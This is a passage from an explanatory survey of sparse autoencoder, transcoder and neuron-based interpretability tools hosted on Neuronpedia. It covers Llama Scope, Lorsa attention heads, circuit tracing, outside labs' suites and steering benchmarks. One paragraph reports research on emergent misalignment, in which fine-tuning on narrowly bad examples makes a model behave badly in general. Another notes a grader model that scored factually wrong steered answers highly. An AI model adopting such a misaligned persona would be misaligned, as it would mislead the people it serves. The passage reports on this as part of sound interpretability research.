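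In one variant of the method, a language model read Neuronpedia's descriptions and marked 11,470 of the 131,072 features as relevant, almost 9%. The researchers then dropped those that never fired on the candidate examples, which left 8,718 features for the TRIDENT-Edge dataset and 7,956 for OR-Bench. There are too many features to sort by hand, so the method relies on existing descriptions of all of them, and any errors in those descriptions carry over.

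The researchers then adapted the SAE by training it further on safety-related documents. On TRIDENT-Edge, 11,776 of the adapted SAE's safety features had index numbers that were not in the original safety set. Most of these features concerned harmful topics, such as money laundering, stalking and Ponzi schemes. This suggests that an SAE trained on general web text can be improved on such topics. But further training can change what a feature responds to, so Neuronpedia's label for a feature's index may no longer be right for the adapted SAE.

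Contamination is a minor concern because 2.9% of the safety documents were prompts from the benchmarks that the researchers later used for evaluation. They used the SAE only to help select data and never gave it the evaluated models' responses, which limits the effect of any contamination.

### Llama Scope R1

OpenMOSS trained a second suite for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* page dates the release to February 2025.

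The weights in OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope-R1-Distill* come in three versions, each trained on 800 million tokens:

- SlimPajama only
- 400 million tokens from SlimPajama and 400 million from OpenR1-Math-220k, a collection of mathematics problems with worked reasoning
- OpenR1-Math-220k only

The files take up 103 gigabytes, which is the space 96 SAEs with 32,768 features each would need at four bytes per number. That would be one SAE for each of 32 layers in each of three mixes.

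OpenMOSS published no explanation of the purpose with the weights, whose README is 31 bytes long, but the design suggests one. An SAE can learn a feature only if the feature fires often enough in its training text, and web pages contain few passages in which the writer works through a problem, notices a mistake and starts again. Because the three versions use the same model and amount of text, a researcher can compare them to see which features appear only when the SAE is trained on such reasoning.

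Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope R1* release lets users browse residual-stream SAEs and search their labels, including some from the mixed and mathematics-only versions. In the mathematics-only SAE at layer 15, GPT-4o mini labelled feature 494 "references to logical reasoning and analysis in problem-solving contexts". This label is so broad that it would fit many features of an SAE trained only on worked mathematics, though it seems to match the suite's purpose.

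### Splitting attention into smaller heads

Both suites describe what a model represents at one token, but not how attention moves information there from other tokens. Each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention heads. Each head scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then copies some information from the highest-scoring tokens. An SAE on the attention output can identify the copied information but can't explain why it came from that token.

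Interpreting attention heads directly works about as badly as interpreting neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier attempt on GPT-2 that left more than 90% of the heads uninterpreted. It attributes this to attention superposition, in which a single head does several jobs and shares jobs with other heads. It proposes low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), which replaces a layer's 32 heads with 32,768 much simpler ones and uses only 128 of them on each token.

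A Lorsa head can write in only one direction, so a single number describes what it does at token i:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j

Here A_ij is the attention weight from token i to token j, and v_j is the amount of relevant information in token j. If a head's attention weights on three tokens are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the tokens' v values are 5, 1 and 0, its strength is 3.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 3.7, nearly all of it from the first token. Lorsa keeps the 128 heads with the largest strengths and adds up their directions. It is trained to make this sum match the output of the original attention block.

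Each group of 128 Lorsa heads shares one rule for which tokens to attend to, which leaves 256 rules per layer. Ideally each head would have its own very simple rule, but performance dropped when the team simplified that part. He and colleagues concede that such a group closely resembles an ordinary attention head with a sparsity constraint on its output. Lorsa has 512 million parameters per layer, compared with 64 million in the original attention. Over 32 layers that makes about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as in the whole language model.

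The extra heads can reveal very specific behavior. When Llama 3.1 8B reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Lorsa heads carry the second number there in the same way.

The evidence on general interpretability comes from a much smaller model, Pythia-160M. In 24 automatically scored comparisons with SAEs of the same size, Lorsa did significantly better in six and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. About a quarter of the learned units were spread over several of the original heads, which supports the superposition account.

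*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025), a follow-up from OpenMOSS, explains why attention is also difficult for SAEs. The team found that about 60% of the available directions account for 99% of the variance in attention outputs. A feature that starts out pointing in other directions has almost nothing to respond to and tends to stay dead, so the team starts features within the directions that the model uses. For Lorsa, this means dividing the Lorsa heads equally among the model's original heads, 1,024 to each in Llama 3.1 8B, and starting each Lorsa head in the directions that its original head reads. Llama Scope's 64 attention-output SAEs predate this fix.

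### Circuit tracing with attention

Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* method draws a graph of the features that lead a model from a prompt to its next word. It replaces the MLPs with transcoders and keeps attention as it was on that prompt. In a standard example, the model has to infer Texas from Dallas to name the state capital, Austin. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the last token but, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, it doesn't explain why the last token attended to "Dallas".

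In July 2025, Anthropic addressed the gap with *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al.), which explains attention patterns through pairs of features. OpenMOSS went further and used Lorsa to replace the attention blocks as well. It calls the combination of Lorsa and transcoders a complete replacement model.

Lin, Chanin and Hanna (April 2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs. Circles stand for transcoder features and triangles for Lorsa heads. Clicking a triangle opens a dashboard that shows which earlier tokens contributed to the head's strength, and a side panel lists the features that made the head attend to those tokens.

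That second list is possible because of how attention scores work. Leaving aside the adjustment for word order, the score between a current token x and an earlier token y is x · My, where M is a fixed matrix of learned weights. If x is a sum of features with strengths f_a and directions d_a, and y a sum with strengths g_b and directions e_b, then

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (d_a · M e_b)

Each term corresponds to one pair of features, so the largest terms show which pairs contributed most to the attention score. In a head that completes names, most of the score might come from a feature for "the current word is Harry" paired with a feature for "the word before this was Harry".

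The graphs cover only Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that has about a fifth as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B. Neuronpedia's page for the model nevertheless lists the release as "Llama Scope 2". The release's Lorsa modules have about 16,000 heads per layer, with 64 active on each token. By October 2026, Neuronpedia had placed Llama Scope 2 among its featured releases, while the original Llama Scope and the R1 suite remained in the ordinary list.

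## Suites from other laboratories and universities

OpenMOSS aimed to cover every layer of a model. Most of the other outside groups on Neuronpedia's release list for November 2026 had narrower aims, such as trying out a training method or studying one layer of a very large model. The table shows the main ones. Neuronpedia's date labels for 2024 are unreliable, so the table gives only the year for those releases and the month Neuronpedia announced them for later ones.

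| Group | Model | Position | Features | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and Chlenski | GPT-2 Small | MLP | 24,576 | Transcoder | 2024 |
| Apollo Research | GPT-2 Small | Residual stream | 46,080 | End-to-end SAE | 2024 |
| OpenAI | GPT-2 Small | Several per layer | 32,768 and 131,072 | TopK SAE | 2024 |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP, layer 23 | 262,144 | Multi-TopK SAE | 2024 |
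| Hanna and Piotrowski | Several, including Gemma 2 2B | MLP | Varies | Transcoder | June 2025 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Residual stream, layer 50 | 65,536 | SAE | November 2025 |
| Andy Arditi | gpt-oss-20b | Residual stream | 131,072 | BatchTopK SAE | November 2025 |
| Lubana, Rager, Hindupur and others | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, layer 15 | About 16,000 | Temporal Feature Analysis | November 2025 |
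| Alibaba | Qwen 3.5 2B, 9B and 27B | Residual stream, one layer each | About 65,000 (9B) | SAE | May 2026 |

### Experiments on GPT-2 Small

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and an activation vector of 768 numbers, so training sparse autoencoders on it takes little compute. Besides Bloom, three groups in the table used it, so readers can compare their methods on the same model.

OpenAI's SAEs come from the project that introduced TopK to language models. The larger ones have about 171 features per dimension of the activation vector, compared with 32 in Llama Scope's wider SAEs. OpenAI used its own file format, so Bloom converted the files for SAELens. The Hugging Face page for the converted files includes a short program that loads them, and Neuronpedia lists Bloom's copy as the location of the weights for *gpt2-small · 7-res_post_32k-oai*.

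The settings on that page list the OpenAI SAE's architecture as "standard", the same term that appears on Neuronpedia's *pythia-70m-deduped · 2-mlp-sm* for an ordinary ReLU SAE. Only the separate activation function field identifies the OpenAI SAE as TopK. The context size is 64 tokens, half the length of Neuronpedia's usual dashboard passages, so results on longer texts may be unreliable, as they were for Bloom's layer 1 SAE. The page offers live search, while Neuronpedia's *gpt2-small · 0-res_post_128k-oai*, for one of the larger SAEs, offers only browsing and label search.

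Apollo Research changed what the SAE learns from. An ordinary SAE tries to reproduce the whole activation vector, including parts that the model never uses. Apollo inserted the reconstruction into the model, ran the remaining layers and compared the predictions with the original ones. The training objective is

KL(p_original ‖ p_SAE) + λ × (sparsity penalty)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of next-token probabilities are identical. An SAE trained this way can drop a large part of the vector if later layers ignore it, but it has to keep a small part that affects the prediction.

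Apollo reported that its SAEs preserved more of the model's performance than ordinary ones while using fewer features per token, and that the features were no harder to interpret. One weakness is that a reconstruction can lead to the right prediction through different computations in the later layers. Apollo therefore trained another version to also match the activations in those layers.

Dunefsky and Chlenski's transcoders have yet another target, an MLP's output, which they predict from the MLP's input. Their main result is that researchers can calculate connections between features from the weights alone, which matters most for circuit tracing.

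### Larger models, fewer layers

EleutherAI's SAE for Llama 3.1 8B is twice as wide as the widest in Llama Scope. It was trained with Multi-TopK, which uses more than one value of K at once. This reduces a problem with ordinary TopK SAEs, which can reconstruct poorly if a user later allows more active features than they had in training. Neuronpedia lists the SAE at layer 23 under the title *Multi TopK SAE for Llama3.1-8B* but offers no live testing for it.

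Goodfire, an interpretability company, released SAEs for two Llama models in January 2025. According to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, the 70B model's SAE uses activations from layer 50 and has an L0 of 121, while the 8B model's SAE uses layer 19 and has an L0 of 91. Neuronpedia's release list includes only the 70B SAE. Goodfire trained the SAEs on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so their features should suit an instruction-tuned model better than features learned from web pages.

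Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* shows how steering can make a model's answers less accurate. The team asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a pirate-speech feature. At a strength of 0.4, a little pirate speech appeared, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most facts were still correct, though the galaxy's size was wrong. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but the language model grading the answers still gave a high score because it judged only coherence and style.

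According to the same post, Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the 70B SAE's features and 30% of the 8B SAE's. Some of these features were dead and others concerned harmful content, mostly graphic descriptions of crime. Safety researchers could request the full versions.

In November 2025, Neuronpedia announced dashboards, labels and live inference for the 70B SAE in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. It added steering on 22 November. Goodfire had retired its demonstration interface and API by February 2026, but the SAE was still on Neuronpedia's release list in November 2026.

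Without Neuronpedia, the weights would still have been available on Hugging Face, but testing features on new text would have required running Llama 3.3 70B, which needs about 140 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits per number. Neuronpedia lets people without such hardware run these tests for as long as it pays for the server. It was still running the model in May 2026, when Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, offered it for a newer tool that translates activations into English.

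Andy Arditi's SAEs for gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, use BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. With K = 50 and 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 50,000 largest feature activations, so a difficult token can have 80 active features and a comma 10. Neuronpedia shows top activations from both chats and ordinary text, which helps readers interpret features that respond to conversation formatting.

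Arditi also trained SAEs to reproduce, with Chen, OpenAI's work on misaligned personas. OpenAI had found that fine-tuning a model on narrowly bad examples, such as incorrect advice, could make it behave badly in general, and that features for a misaligned persona helped explain the change. The reproduction covers every fourth layer from 3 to 27 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Because these models are open, outside researchers can examine the claim without access to the internals of OpenAI's proprietary models.

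Temporal Feature Analysis, by Lubana, Rager, Hindupur and others, is meant to describe both what context contributes to a token's representation and what is specific to that token. Its demonstration on Neuronpedia compares the representations of all tokens in a passage and displays their similarities as a grid.

Alibaba trained Qwen Scope for its own models. Neuronpedia hosts the Qwen Scope SAEs for layer 11 of Qwen 3.5 2B, layer 15 of the 9B model and layer 31 of the 27B model. Lin and Chanin announced these in May 2026, along with single-layer SAEs by Adam Karvonen for four sizes of Qwen 3, from 1.7B to 32B, and one by Bartosz Cywiński for Olmo 3 32B. An SAE on a single middle layer is enough for browsing features or steering, but not for tracing how a feature in one layer produces another in the next.

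Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 cover many layers and positions of the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models, respectively. Google launched each suite with a Neuronpedia demonstration. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features across 10 models for Gemma Scope 2, although the team was still uploading some of the dashboards and labels. In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many of the labels for the first Gemma Scope with new ones from a method designed for reasoning models.

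### Transcoders for circuit tracing

Circuit tracing needs a transcoder at every layer. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built circuit-tracer, an open-source library for circuit tracing, in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Neuronpedia hosts the transcoders they supplied. Hanna now co-writes Neuronpedia's newsletters, so these transcoders are close to being an in-house suite.

Users can generate a graph for Gemma 2 2B with either Gemma Scope's transcoders or the Fellows' cross-layer transcoders. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. One feature can therefore represent something that ordinary transcoders would have to learn again at each layer.

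Neuronpedia gives each graph a replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through features. The rest passes through error terms, which represent what the transcoders failed to reconstruct. Giuseppe Birardi's automatically simplified graphs for questions about US state capitals scored about 0.54, so nearly half of the influence passed through error terms.

The library now supports more than its original transcoders. Since January 2026 it has accepted any model in Hugging Face's Transformers library. In April, Lin and colleagues announced support for TopK transcoders by Zhao and others at Meta.

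### AxBench and the choice of features

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark from the Stanford NLP Group, tests whether a method can make a model include a given concept in its answer to an instruction. Its main finding is also its subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders". This is some of the best-known evidence against SAEs, and Neuronpedia hosts a release from the project.

Several replies argue that the problem was partly in how features were chosen for AxBench. An automatic label usually describes the text that activates a feature, which may differ from what the feature makes the model write. For example, someone who chose Llama Scope's feature 20995 for its label about temporal context would probably make the model write the word "paper" instead.

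*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that most features are strongly tied either to certain inputs or to certain outputs, and only a few to both. It scored each feature by its effect on the model's output and removed the low-scoring ones. At layer 31, the remaining SAE features outperformed every other method that edits the model's activations, and at layer 20 they reached 90.7% of the best method's performance. This comparison excludes prompting, which doesn't require access to the activations.

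*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) tested five types of SAE on three language models. Filtering features by output score gave average steering scores of 0.233, 0.292 and 0.255. Choosing features by how much they changed the model's confidence in its next token did better on all three models.

However, the output score is not always reliable. *From Input to Output* (2026) had a language model examine both what activated each feature and what the feature did to the output. On 500 concepts, using Gemma Scope features at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, this method beat the output-score filter by 30.5% and no filter by 23.2%, measured across different numbers of retained features. This implies that the output-score filter did about 6% worse than no filter. The unfiltered features themselves averaged only 0.140 on AxBench's scale of 0 to 2.

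The strongest result for SAEs comes from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), whose method came close to the performance of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. The SAE method uses labelled examples to choose and label the features, so it is somewhat less convenient than a ready-made suite. The paper also found that a low L0 may not be crucial for steering, whereas in Goodfire's experience sparser SAEs steered better.

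Together, the replies make a good case that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They also show that searching Neuronpedia's labels and steering with the first match is one of the least effective ways to use the suites.

### The return to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because individual neurons seemed uninterpretable. In 2026, several groups studied neurons again and found them more useful than expected. Neurons are already part of the model, so they need no extra training, and using all of them leaves no reconstruction error.

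Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B directly with Llama Scope's narrower SAEs. They looked for small circuits that make the model choose the right verb after phrases like "The secretaries near the cars". To test a circuit C, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured m, the model's preference for the correct verb form:

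faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every unit set to its average. If m is 5 for the full model, 1 for ∅ and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9.

Earlier comparisons had treated the numbers in an MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP, before the layer mixes them, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. With a better way to estimate each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect faithfulness, which closed the gap with the SAEs. These results were for verb agreement, an easy task, but the team also found neurons for the steps from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

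*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers one reason why the two approaches can perform so similarly. In 13 open transcoders, the researchers found many features that nearly copy a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they add to the output. In the late layers of Gemma 3 1B, these copies were 5.9% of the features but 57.9% of the activations. In the 27B model, they were 37.1% of the features and 82.8% of the activations. The copies were also the features most likely to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

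Transcoders still reconstructed the MLP's output much more accurately than neurons did, and their features had fewer unrelated meanings at moderate activation strengths. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the chosen transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while this almost never happened with neurons. Neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders, but only after the researchers trained a small linear correction. Without it, neurons did worse on both predictions and reconstruction.

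Goodfire has made the boldest claims for neurons. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figure depends on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job.

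The following month, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. The passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text, which made the task easier than if they had been on similar subjects. Curt Tigges, the lead author, had earlier worked at Decode Research.

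*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity claim on 23 models. At the same 2.9% rise in loss, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is a lot to examine. Goodfire had also left the expert that processes every token out of its count. With that expert included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

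In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its Fellows programme, examine what neurons output as well as what activates them. They describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that adds the name "John" in response to questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The texts that activate the neuron seem unrelated, and an automatic description of them missed the name. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

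*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Similarly, SAEs can steer well after careful selection but seldom beat a trained classifier at detection.

According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, the site added 8.6 million neurons in November 2026, along with 1.3 million community explanations. Even if each explanation covered a different neuron, about 85% of the neurons would have none. The same update introduced ICA Lens, which uses independent component analysis, a statistical method, to find readable directions in activations without training a large SAE. Neurons exist only inside MLPs, while most of the suites in the table describe the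 residual stream, which also carries information that attention has moved from other tokens. The neuron results therefore can't directly replace an SAE for the residual stream.
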